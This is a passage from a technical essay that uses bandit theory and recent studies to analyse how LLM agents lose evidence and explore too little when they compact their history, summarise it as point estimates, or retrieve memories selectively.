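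Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Slipstream* that about 90 per cent of the compaction failures they found were omissions. In one search task, an agent had three candidate names and had partly confirmed "Tom", but its summary listed only the other two. Tom was the right answer, and the agent never came back to it. An agent cannot easily notice such an error, because everything it does afterwards is consistent with the summary.

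Slipstream lets the agent continue with the old context while another model call summarises it. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime, and Slipstream repairs the summary if it lacks something those steps relied on. With Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified, and compaction at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, success rose from 20–23 per cent to 29–31 per cent. Without the judge, running the two calls in parallel saved time but did not improve accuracy.

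The judge reviews only about four steps on these coding tasks. That is usually enough to reveal errors that soon affect behaviour, since 88 per cent of the errors that Chen and colleagues observed on these tasks appeared within three steps. But the check cannot ensure that summaries keep evidence the agent won't need until much later. If an agent compares A and B again after 200 steps, the judge has no basis for rejecting an early summary that omits the results for B.

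### The history on disk

Compaction can leave the raw history in storage, so an agent could write a fresh summary whenever it needs one, but agents rarely do because it is slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens, each new summary would take an estimated 26 minutes and cost $13 at the prices of Claude Fable 5. Reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5. The 26 minutes is the time needed to write the summary at about 65 tokens per second. Writing a new summary for each of 200 queries would cost $2,600, even if the history stopped growing.

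Rereading costs less if the agent writes only a short answer. Reading the whole record and writing a 500-token answer costs about $8 and takes about eight seconds of writing, plus the time to read. Prompt caching, which reuses earlier processing of the same text, can reduce the cost further. A text search costs almost nothing, but it works only if the agent searches for the right terms.

Salle and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by saving the full history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. No model clearly benefited on any of their three benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent whose summary omits a fact may have no reason to open the file.

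The tasks may also have required little from the file. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the benchmarks, where the goal is fixed and the agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its own files on disk. They used only a few tasks with two runs each, so they could have missed a small loss. They contrast their results with an earlier test in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. A posterior also depends on every line of the agent's history, so the high scores on coding tasks are weak evidence that a summary preserves one.

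### A test with a known posterior

Salle and colleagues call for tasks whose constraints an agent cannot recover from its files, such as long sessions in which the user's instructions change. Colaco and Lahjouji propose a benchmark that tests whether a method can answer late questions about discarded evidence and identify what it has lost. Neither proposal compares the agent's beliefs with an exact posterior.

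An experiment with a bandit record could separate errors caused by a poor summariser from errors caused by not knowing the later questions. Researchers could give an agent 15,000 results from 20 options with fixed payout probabilities, tell it that later questions will concern those probabilities, and have it summarise the record. The success and failure counts for each option, forty numbers in all, are enough to compute the exact posterior, so a large error would show that the summariser fails even when a short, perfect summary exists. If the answers are right, the researchers could then ask something the agent didn't expect, such as whether option 7 paid more often straight after a failure of option 3. An error there would come from not knowing the question in advance, and a better summary of the same length might not prevent it.

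They would then repeat the test on the same 15,000 results with one, three, ten and thirty compactions. Because the evidence stays the same, any increase in error would come from the repeated compaction. The earlier controls, the raw record and a summary of exact counts, would show how much of the error comes from reading.

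## What happens when a summary keeps the best guess and drops the uncertainty?

Suppose an agent compacts its history to "A succeeded 0% of the time, B 50%". This is a point-estimate summary, and it fits many different records. In one of them, the agent has pulled A once and failed, and B has succeeded in 5 of 10 pulls. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(1,2) for A and Beta(6,6) for B. A draw from Beta(1,2) exceeds a number b with probability (1−b)², so Thompson sampling picks A with probability

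𝔼[(1−θ_B)²] = (6 × 7)/(12 × 13) ≈ 0.27.

The summary would read the same if A had failed in all 100 pulls. The exponent would then be 101 instead of 2, and the probability of picking A would be about 2 in 10 million. An agent should keep testing A after one failure and drop it after 100, but it can't tell from the summary alone which happened. If it treats both records as equally likely, it will pick A about 13 per cent of the time. That is half the right rate after one failure and hundreds of thousands of times the right rate after 100.

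Without the counts, the agent also can't update its estimates correctly. Suppose the summary gives A a success rate of 67 per cent and the next pull of A fails. The new rate is 50 per cent if A had succeeded in 2 of 3 pulls, but 66.4 per cent if it had succeeded in 200 of 300.

### How one early failure locks the agent in

An agent that has only success rates will probably pick the option with the higher one. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.5, and the agent starts by pulling each once. In 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 per cent of runs, A fails and B succeeds, so A's success rate is 0 and B's is 1. B's rate will fall as the agent keeps pulling it, but it can never reach 0 because the record contains a success, so the agent never returns to A.

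Every further step costs 0.2 on average, so the expected regret over T steps is at least

0.15 × 0.2 × (T − 2) ≈ 0.03·T.

This comes to about 30 after 1,000 steps and 30,000 after a million. The true figure is higher because the agent can also get stuck on B in other ways, such as when both first pulls succeed and A then fails several times. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a two-option problem with one sample of each option as the classic argument for exploration.

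Counts alone do not prevent lock-in, because a greedy agent can stay with B forever even if its posterior is exact. The agent also needs a decision rule that uses the counts.

### General results on greedy choice

A longer trial period helps less than one might expect, because A doesn't have to fail every time for the agent to abandon it. If the agent begins with ten pulls of each option, the probability that A fails all ten times is only about 6 in a million. But the agent also abandons A if A's average is lower than B's at the end of the trial and B's average stays above A's afterwards.

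Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, turned this idea into what they describe as the first general results on the failure of greedy choice. They model customers who read all earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better. Together, these customers are equivalent to a single greedy agent. If the agent starts with N samples of each option and the gap Δ between the payout probabilities is at most of order 1/√N, then with probability at least of order 1/√N it never picks the better option again. Its regret over T rounds is therefore at least of order (Δ/√N)·T. Starting with 100 times as many samples makes this lower bound only ten times smaller, provided Δ is still within the 1/√N limit for the larger N. For larger gaps, the bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially with N·Δ².

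The proof combines two independent events. In the first, the better option's average after N samples is slightly below the worse option's true payout, which is fairly likely if the gap between the options is small. In the second, the worse option's running average never drops below a threshold set just under its true payout. The probability of the second event is at least proportional to the distance between the threshold and that payout, and this distance is about 1/√N here. When both events occur, the worse option looks better at every step.

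Banihashem and colleagues also cover agents that take some account of uncertainty. They give each option the confidence interval

average ± √(η/n),

where n is the number of pulls and η sets the width. An agent may value an option at any point in its interval, so it can be optimistic, pessimistic or swayed by recent results. If η stays fixed as the run gets longer, regret is still linear in the worst case, although the bound on the failure probability falls exponentially as η grows. Standard algorithms avoid this because their η grows with log T. An agent that always picks the option with the highest lower end, a natural rule for a cautious agent, gets stuck with a probability of at least the same order as a greedy one.

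In this formula, a 95 per cent interval corresponds to an η of about 1.8, so a summary that gives A's success rate as "0.6 ± 0.1" at this level implies about 184 pulls. Stating an interval preserves the amount of evidence, but the agent has to widen the interval as the run gets longer rather than always use the 95 per cent version.

### Problems in which greedy choice works

An agent may know something about how the payouts of different options are related. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when such knowledge keeps a greedy agent from getting stuck on a worse option. Their central concept is the decoy, a possible world in which an option that is not really the best pays the same as it does in reality, but every other option pays less. In the running example, a world where B pays 0.5 and A pays 0.3 is a decoy. An agent that pulls only B gets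 the same results in both worlds, so it never learns which one it is in.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of possible worlds, greedy choice can get stuck for ever if a decoy exists. After one sample of each option, this has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of happening, so expected regret is linear. If no decoy exists, regret is logarithmic. For example, suppose the agent knows that the two payout probabilities add up to 1.2. Once it learns that B pays out with probability 0.5, it can work out that A's probability is 0.7 and switch. Almost any sensible algorithm can solve such problems easily, so the success of greedy choice on them is not strong evidence in its favour.

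Varied contexts can also replace deliberate exploration. A clothing shop's assistant that recommends coats to customers in cold places and shirts to those in warm ones sees results for both products without ever choosing one just to learn about it. Earlier work proved that greedy choice does well if rewards follow a linear formula and the contexts vary enough. The shared formula is essential because it lets the assistant apply what it learned from one customer to the next. If the assistant instead keeps a separate average for each type of customer, each type becomes a separate bandit problem with its own risk of lock-in. Even with a shared formula, the assistant can't update the formula's weights correctly if its summary contains only their current values.

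Greedy choice is also nearly harmless when there are very many good options. Banihashem and colleagues cite results for problems with far more than √T options whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent may abandon the best option after an unlucky start, but it will probably settle on another that is almost as good. Fixing a bug resembles this case when many fixes are acceptable. If the bug has a single hidden cause, the task is closer to the problem with options A and B, because dropping the true explanation too early can lead to large losses of reward.

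### Evidence that LLM agents choose greedily

An LLM might explore even when its summary omits the uncertainty, for instance because its instructions tell it to. But the evidence suggests that models often explore too little even when they have all the information they need.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 models play a bandit with ten options for 50 steps, with the raw record in their input. With written reasoning, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40 per cent of the options on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried 65 per cent. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent. The models stopped trying new options after about ten steps because they kept going back to the best one they had already seen. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever option filled most of its input, doing so in up to 96 per cent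 of its choices, whatever the rewards.

In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to compute an upper-confidence-bound score for each option (its average reward plus an exploration bonus) and then act on the scores. The model identified the right option in 87 per cent of its calculations. When its calculation was right, it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time and chose the best of the options it had already tried 58 per cent of the time, even though the measure of uncertainty was in its own text.

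The most effective remedy in their tests was to make the agent try every option once at the start, which brought the largest model close to the standard algorithm. This result needs caution because trying everything once and then following the averages is the procedure that locks in on B in at least 15 per cent of runs in the earlier example. Its regret grows linearly, but over 50 steps that is hard to distinguish from slower growth.

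*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the role of counts. An LLM had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. At each of 50 rounds, the prompt gave the number of questions each agent had received and its success rate. It also included a warning that an agent with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 still tended to choose the same agent in nearly all rounds of a run, and in many runs that agent was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others in several settings, but much less systematically than the standard algorithm.

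Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B more help, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds.

| Information in the prompt | Runs locked in on the worse agent |
|---|---|
| Counts and success rates | 50.0% |
| The same, plus the formula for the exploration score | 23.3% |
| The same, plus scores computed by a program | 0.0% |

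With counts alone, the model ended up with the worse agent as often as if it had picked one by coin toss at the start and never switched. With the computed scores, its regret was about half as large, almost the same as when the algorithm acted alone. For this small model, the main obstacle was turning the counts into a decision.

Random output is a poor substitute for exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) fitted a behavioural model to LLM choices in two-option bandits and found that the LLMs learned slowly and chose almost deterministically. Raising the temperature made the choices look more varied but didn't change this strategy. A higher temperature adds the same randomness however much evidence there is, whereas Thompson sampling becomes less random as evidence accumulates.

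The same tendency appears in scientific tasks. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five frontier models chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein design and catalysis. The reasoning models preferred well-understood candidates more strongly than any of the statistical methods, and their proposals stayed close to experiments already in the context. Even with a tool that estimated uncertainty, the proposals were only about as novel as a greedy statistical method's. Removing the history from the context restored exploration, although an agent without a history can't learn from its past results.

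### A test that isolates the uncertainty

None of these experiments compares two summaries that differ only in whether they show the amount of evidence. Choi and colleagues showed the counts in every condition, and the biochemical tool supplied estimates and uncertainty together. The one prompt that worked for Krishnamurthy and colleagues also contained both counts and averages. It is therefore unclear how much worse an LLM agent does when its summary omits the counts.

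A direct test could have a program keep the true record and show the model one of four summaries:

- success rates only;
- success rates and counts;
- success rates and confidence intervals;
- success rates and a verbal rating, such as "tried once, very unsure".

Researchers could begin with single decisions. In each test, option B would have succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and option A in either 0 of 1 or 0 of 100, and the model would estimate the probability that A is better. If the prompts give only success rates, the two cases look identical, so the model's answers can't differ systematically. If the prompts give counts, the exact answer falls from 27 per cent in the first case to almost zero in the second, and the size of the change in the model's answer would show whether it uses the counts.

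The summaries must not reveal the counts by accident. A success rate of 0.643 is only possible after at least 14 pulls, so the program should round heavily. It should also hide the step number and earlier summaries, because a model that sees A's rate drop from 67 to 50 per cent after one failure can work out that A had been pulled only three times before.

The model would then play complete runs with each type of summary, and researchers would measure lock-in and regret at several horizons. They would need about 140 runs per type of summary to detect a fall in lock-in from 15 to 5 per cent. For comparison, a program could run Thompson sampling on the counts. If the program does well but the model does equally badly with and without counts, the problem is the model's decision rule, and better summaries alone won't help.

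### Keeping the counts

The simplest fix is to write "0 of 1" instead of "0%", because the counts are a sufficient statistic when rewards are 0 or 1. Given the results of Choi and colleagues, a program should also turn the counts into exploration scores or draw posterior samples.

The program may not have to control every choice. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is enough for a small random share of choices, q, to use upper confidence bounds. The rest can be greedy or even pessimistic, as long as they stay within the confidence intervals. For two options and intervals that widen with log T, regret is then at most of order log T/(q·Δ). If the program made one choice in 20 and the LLM made the rest, the bound would be about 20 times larger than if the program made them all, but still logarithmic. An LLM that ignores the evidence would violate the condition that its choices stay within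 the confidence intervals.

### Keeping several hypotheses

Counts help little when an agent is trying to identify a hidden word or the cause of a bug. The agent can instead carry forward several explanations with a probability for each, as ABBEL's written beliefs sometimes did. It can then sample one and act on it. The agent in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* doesn't need separate statistics for every possible Wordle guess, because the target word determines the game's response to each one.

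A short list of hypotheses can represent the width of a posterior. In the opening example, suppose the agent saves ten pairs of payout probabilities drawn from the posterior after A's single failure. On average, A is better in 2.7 of them, so an agent that picks a pair at random and acts on it tests A at the right average rate. If A had failed 100 times, almost certainly none of the pairs would favour A. But even after a single failure, there is a 4 per cent chance that all ten pairs favour B, and the agent would then never test A unless it added new hypotheses. A longer list reduces this risk but takes up more of the context.

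### Exploring on a fixed schedule

An agent can also avoid permanent lock-in without measuring its uncertainty. For every t, it uses about t^(2/3) of the first t steps as tests, alternating between A and B. On all other steps, it picks the option with the higher average over the test steps. For two options, the summary needs only the two averages and the current step number.

By step t, each option has had about m = t^(2/3)/2 tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their true values, puts the probability that the worse option has the higher average at no more than exp(−m·Δ²). The expected loss on a step that is not a test is therefore at most

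Δ·exp(−m·Δ²) ≤ 0.43/√m,

whatever the gap. Added up over T steps, these losses come to at most about 0.9·T^(2/3). The tests themselves cost at most 0.5·T^(2/3), since half of them go to the better option. Total regret is thus of order T^(2/3), which is sublinear but grows faster than the √T of Thompson sampling.

With payout probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the schedule loses at most about 1,100 over a million steps, while the agent that only compares success rates loses at least 30,000 on average. Over 1,000 steps, however, the schedule is guaranteed only to lose no more than about 80, which is little assurance for short tasks. The tests also have to become rarer over time, because an agent that tests on a constant 5 per cent of steps loses 0.005 per step indefinitely, and its regret is again linear.

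The agent uses the step number to decide when to test. Because the schedule is fixed, it can also work out from that number how many tests each option has had, so it can update the test averages correctly after compaction. But it discards the results of all its other steps, which are most of the evidence. It can't recover the full posterior from what remains, so when a user asks how likely A is to be better, the agent may be far less certain than the full record would justify.

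*DORA Explorer* applies a related idea to language models, with a parameter that rises over the run to shift the agent from exploring to exploiting. Any such schedule needs a list of things to try, so if a summary has dropped one of the possible causes of a bug, the agent can't set aside steps to test that cause.

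## Are retrieved memories a fair sample of the evidence?

An agent that keeps its transcripts on disk can copy a few old episodes into its context at each step. Unlike a summary, a copied episode is word for word what happened. But the copies cover only a small part of the record, and the agent usually picks them because they look useful. How it picks them determines whether it can apply Bayes' rule to them as if they were all its data.

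### How a retrieval score works

*Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, gives each stored record the score

score = α₁·recency + α₂·importance + α₃·relevance.

Recency falls exponentially with the time since the agent last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from a language model, and relevance measures how similar the record is to the current situation. The program rescales each part to a 0–1 range, combines them using weights, and puts the highest-scoring records into the context. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, and the original code sets all three weights to 1. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the scheme to coding agents with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance.

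Suppose an old build failure has a recency of 0.1, an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.6, while a routine edit from a minute ago has 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5. The edit scores higher with equal weights, 1.7 to 1.6, but the build failure scores higher with the coding agent's weights, 3.65 to 2.4.

Some systems also score memories by past success. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes MemRL, which filters memories by similarity and then ranks them by a learned estimate of how much each contributes to solving tasks. One method in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) favours successful and frequently used memories over failed, old and unused ones when deciding which to keep.

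### When a subset can stand in for the whole record

Write D for the retrieved records, O for the records left out, and S for the fact that the agent selected D. The likelihood of what the agent sees is

p(D, S | θ) = sum over all possible O of p(D, O | θ) · p(S | D, O).

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin showed that the last factor can be dropped when the probability of selecting these records does not depend on the contents of the records left out, and the selection rule carries no separate information about θ. Selection is then ignorable, and the agent can update on D alone.

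A random draw meets this condition. Suppose an option has paid 500 times in 1,000 pulls, so the full posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.016. If a program draws ten of these pulls at random and five of them paid, the posterior is Beta(6,6), which has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.14. Another draw might contain three successes or seven, but the posterior is wide enough to allow for that.

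The table applies the condition to the usual retrieval rules, assuming that the number of pulls of each option was fixed in advance.

| Selection rule | Does it depend on results left out? | Can the agent ignore the selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | No | Yes |
| Similarity of task descriptions written before the outcome | No | Yes, for questions about similar tasks |
| Time since last retrieval | Only through earlier retrievals | Only if the earlier retrievals were ignorable |
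| Importance, rated after the outcome | Usually | No |
| Past success | Yes | No |

### Ten retrieved successes

Now suppose the agent retrieves by past success and gets ten successes from the same 1,000 pulls. If it treats them as all its data, its posterior is Beta(11,1), with a mean of 0.92. The option actually succeeds half the time, but under this posterior, the probability that its success rate is one half or lower is about 1 in 2,000.

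To update correctly, the agent has to include the selection rule in the likelihood. If the rule returns ten successes whenever the store contains that many, the retrieved records show only that the option has paid at least ten times. The correct posterior therefore depends on how many pulls the store holds. With a uniform prior and 1,000 pulls, it has a mean of 0.505 and is almost as wide as the prior. With 20 pulls, the mean is 0.73. Beta(11,1) is correct only if the store holds exactly ten pulls.

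A retrieval rule that favours successes does less damage than one that returns only successes. If each success is four times as likely to be retrieved as each failure, an option that succeeds half the time shows about 80 per cent successes among the retrieved records. An agent that knows this factor can correct for it by dividing the odds of success in those records by four. But if the rule never returns failures, the agent can't estimate the success rate from the retrieved records alone.

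Retrieving only successes also distorts comparisons between options. In the running example, where A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with 0.5, ten retrieved successes for each option give identical posteriors. Thompson sampling then picks B half the time and loses an average of 0.1 per step relative to always picking A, no matter how many pulls are stored. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), which concerns agents that run mobile networks, makes the general point that retrieving useful memories and retrieving representative ones are separate design goals, and that progress on one does not establish the other.

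### The bias that was there before retrieval

Even a complete record is not a random sample of an option's results, because earlier results influenced how often the agent tried it. Suppose an agent tries option A once, then tries it nine more times only if the first try succeeded. If A succeeds half the time, the success rate in the agent's record averages 27.5 per cent over many runs, because half the runs end after a single failure.

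An agent that updates on its complete record can ignore this bias. The bias matters if the agent retrieves one random pull of A and no longer knows how many times it pulled A. If the retrieved pull was a success, the usual update gives a posterior mean of 0.67, while the correct posterior, which accounts for the agent's stopping rule, has a mean of 0.74. If it was a failure, the means are 0.33 and 0.37.

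Here the random draw removes the context that had made the original bias harmless, although it adds no preference for successes or failures. To restore that context, the agent would need its full list of actions and the rule that produced them, and nobody can write down that rule for choices made by a language model.

### All episodes, rewarded episodes and random subsets

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of choosing past episodes. It turns text classification into a contextual bandit in which the model reads a customer's query, names a category, and learns only whether its answer was right. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B after 10,000 queries on two datasets, Banking77 (77 categories) and CLINC150 (150 categories). Regret is the total number of wrong answers.

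| Episodes in the context | Banking77 accuracy (%) | Banking77 regret | CLINC150 accuracy (%) | CLINC150 regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.4 | 8,624 | 17.0 | 8,280 |
| Rewarded only | 64.8 | 4,358 | 83.6 | 2,280 |
| Random tenth of all | 45.8 | 5,943 | 58.2 | 4,688 |
| Random tenth of rewarded | 66.0 | 4,613 | 81.4 | 2,790 |

"All" is accurate only until the model's window fills, at about 1,700 Banking77 episodes, after which the program drops the oldest. The random subsets never filled the window. The runs also differ in temperature, which was 2 without random subsets and 1 with them.

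These results don't contradict the Beta(11,1) example, even though selecting by success more than tripled accuracy on Banking77, because the rewards here are deterministic. A category that was right for a query is always right for it, so one success identifies the right category, while a failure rules out only one of 77. Retrieving only successes therefore can't lead the agent to overestimate a category's success rate for that query. Monea and colleagues also ran a test in which they inverted 10 per cent of the rewards, but its contexts included failures as well as successes. They did not test success-only retrieval with noisy rewards, which in theory should cause overestimation.

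Seeing failures as well as successes would never make an exact Bayesian do worse on average. It did make the models do worse, so leaving failures out helps by compensating for their poor use of the evidence. The models answered without written reasoning, and Monea and colleagues suggest that they may need to reason explicitly about a mistake to learn from it.

### Why random subsets can aid exploration

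Drawing a new random subset at each step also makes the agent's choices vary, much as estimates do in the bootstrap. The bootstrap recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to gauge the estimate's uncertainty. An agent that draws one resample and acts greedily on it imitates Thompson sampling without computing a posterior.

Suppose A has failed once and each record has a 10 per cent chance of entering the context. A then looks untried in 90 per cent of contexts, so a model that tries new options may pick it. If A has failed 100 times, only about 3 in 100,000 contexts contain none of those failures. Exploration therefore declines as evidence accumulates, while still preventing the greedy lock-in that a single early failure can cause.

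Random retrieval only roughly imitates Thompson sampling. With a tenth of the records, the estimates vary about three times as much as they should, so the agent explores for longer. The share of records retrieved also matters, because an agent that always retrieves five episodes, however large its store, never becomes more certain. If the store holds only successes, an option that has failed every time looks untried, even after 100 attempts.

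Drawing fresh subsets takes a lot of compute because the model has to process a new context at every step. Monea and colleagues also tried keeping eight contexts between queries, adding each rewarded episode to each context with a probability of 10 per cent and picking one context at random per query. Llama did almost as well this way and processed about 190 times fewer tokens on Banking77. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, collapsed because one context came to favour a single category and the answers it produced spread that bias to the other contexts. The model learned reliably only with more than 32 contexts.

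### Agents that copy what they retrieve

The Bayesian analysis assumes that the agent weighs retrieved episodes as evidence, but LLM agents often imitate them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, even when that stored output is wrong. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks.

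| Episodes added to the store | Hospital records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed set of examples) | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those an LLM approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same driving episodes but replaced the agent's outputs with the correct paths. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the original and corrected versions grew over time, because the agent copied old errors and then stored the copies.

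They also tested a rule that deletes a record if the tasks that used it went badly on average. When the tasks were judged against the correct answers, the rule raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When an LLM judged them, the rule lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

A deployed agent rarely has the correct answers to check its work against. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyses agents that grade their own episodes and warns that a wrong solution with a good grade gets reinforced as a precedent. Suppose half of an agent's solutions are right, and its grader approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the agent stores every approved solution as a success, 24 per cent of its stored solutions are wrong, and an agent that copies its memories will repeat those errors.

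Rules that an agent infers from its episodes can distort the evidence it collects later. An agent that believes keys are always in drawers searches only drawers, so every key in its record was found in a drawer. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it error reproduction when a faulty rule shapes new episodes and the agent infers the same rule from them again. In Bayesian terms, the agent counts its own belief as fresh evidence.

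Across three benchmarks and three models, agents succeeded on an average of 53.5 per cent of new tasks when they stored their episodes, 49.0 per cent when they stored inferred rules and 49.3 per cent when they stored both. The best design stored episodes, wrote advice from them for each task and then discarded the advice, and it succeeded on 59.9 per cent. Keeping the advice cut Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, but the drop with Qwen3-Coder-Next was only 3.3 points.

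That design also has a mode that deliberately retrieves failures and turns them into warnings. The agents chose this mode for 14 to 29 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. So failures can help when part of the system reasons about them explicitly, which fits Monea and colleagues' explanation of their own results. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the design does not remove the feedback entirely, because the stored episodes still reflect the advice the agent followed at the time.

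### Subsampling with a regret guarantee

A small sample of the record can be enough for near-optimal regret if an algorithm chooses it well. Baudry, Russac and Cappé (2021), in *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits*, study an algorithm that compares options in "duels". The option with the most pulls is the leader, and the others are challengers. If a challenger has n pulls, the algorithm compares its average reward with the average of the leader's last n pulls. The challenger gets a pull if its average is at least as high, and the leader gets one if no challenger wins. The algorithm also pulls any option that has had no more than √(log r) pulls by round r. This rule alone gives each option four pulls over a million rounds.

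A greedy agent can get stuck on B when A has failed once and B, which succeeds half the time, leads. An agent that compares equal-sized samples sets A's average of 0 against only B's latest result, so A gets another pull as soon as B fails. If A has failed ten times in a row, it gets another pull only when B's last ten pulls all failed, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The leader keeps producing new results, so each challenger is eventually compared with many different samples, and a good option that started badly gets further chances.

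Baudry and colleagues also let the algorithm discard old rewards. At round r, it keeps only the most recent rewards for each option, up to a limit of order (log r)². If the constant in front is 1, that is 191 rewards per option after a million rounds. For common reward models, such as 0-or-1 rewards, they prove that regret still grows as log T with the best possible constant. Over a long run, the best option usually leads and the others have only about log T pulls each, so the duels don't need the leader's older rewards.

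Typical retrieval systems lack three features of the algorithm. It stores rewards separately for each option, so a long run of pulls of A can't push out the results for B. It keeps the pull counts, which it uses to identify the leader and set the sample sizes. It also selects rewards by time, never by outcome. The guarantee covers only regret, and 191 rewards do not give the full posterior for an option pulled 900,000 times. The guarantee also requires a fixed list of options, which a debugging agent doesn't have.

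### Choosing records and reweighting them

Selection by outcome does no harm if the agent corrects for it with weights. A Bayesian coreset is a small set of records x₁, …, x_m with weights such that

w₁·log p(x₁ | θ) + … + w_m·log p(x_m | θ) ≈ log p(all records | θ)

for every θ that matters. This has the same form as the weighted log-likelihood used earlier to describe uneven reading, but here a program picks the weights deliberately. For the option with 500 successes in 1,000 pulls, one success and one failure with a weight of 500 each reproduce the full posterior exactly.

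The weights have to come from the full record. Suppose an agent retrieves eight successes and two failures, and knows that each success was four times as likely to be retrieved as each failure. Giving each failure four times the weight of a success corrects the estimated success rate to 0.5. But if the agent then scales the weights to add up to 1,000 pulls, it will be far more certain of that estimate than ten records can justify.

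Building a coreset requires reading the whole history at least once and having a formula for the likelihood, which exists for payouts but not for most text. The language model would also have to give a record labelled "stands for 500 episodes" the weight of 500 episodes. Like a table of counts, a coreset for payout rates loses the order of the results.

### Feedback only on what was loaded

An agent could try to learn which memories are worth retrieving, as MemRL does, but a memory left out of the context produces almost no evidence about its value. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) analyse this problem for files such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session.

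When an instruction is loaded, the session transcripts show whether it was relevant, whether the agent followed it, and sometimes whether following it did harm. An absent instruction leaves evidence only when someone notices a problem it would have prevented. The rate at which this happens is the probability that the instruction was relevant times the probability that a reviewer then notices the gap. Without further assumptions, no amount of data can separate these two probabilities, and the rate does not show how much the instruction would have helped.

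A rule that deletes the instructions an agent ignores can remove the best ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the agent follows a helpful instruction 10 per cent of the time and a nearly worthless one 80 per cent of the time. If each were alone in the file, the helpful instruction would be worth 0.249 per session and the other 0.021. With enough sessions, the rule almost certainly deletes the helpful one.

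It can be impossible to learn whether to keep even a single instruction. Suppose including an instruction lowers the reward by 0.1 in every session, and the agent needs and follows it in half of them. If following it adds 0.1 each time, keeping it lowers the average reward by 0.05 per session. If following it adds 0.3, keeping it raises the average by 0.05. Transcripts that record compliance but not the size of the gain look the same in both cases, so any policy has a regret of at least 0.025·T in one of them, or 25 over 1,000 sessions. If the gains are measured, Liu and colleagues prove a sublinear regret bound for a policy that tries candidate files in batches and then commits to the best one, under further assumptions about how instructions compete for attention.

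Loading everything would avoid the censoring, but models then follow less of it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed an average of 23.8 relevant instructions per task when an instruction file held 200 instructions, and 4.0 when it held all 3,200, after a correction for chance. The instructions were about how to word a response, so the experiment did not measure how models use past episodes as evidence.

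The same censoring affects retrieval by past success. A memory with a poor early score stays out of the context, so its score can't recover. An agent could reserve two of its ten retrieval slots for records drawn at random from the whole store and label them as random. Neglected memories that turn out to be useful could then raise their scores, and over many steps the random slots would produce a sample selected without regard to past success.

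## How regret grows with the horizon when evidence is lost

An agent may lose only a little evidence each time it truncates, compacts or selectively retrieves its history. How much this weakens a regret guarantee depends on how the losses add up over a long task.

### An information budget for Thompson sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, compare the reward an agent gives up with the information it gains. Write A* for the best option and H for the entropy of A* under the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is about which option is best. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For ten options that are equally likely to be the best, H is ln 10, or about 2.3. The information ratio at each step is

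(expected regret at this step)² / (information gained about A* at this step).

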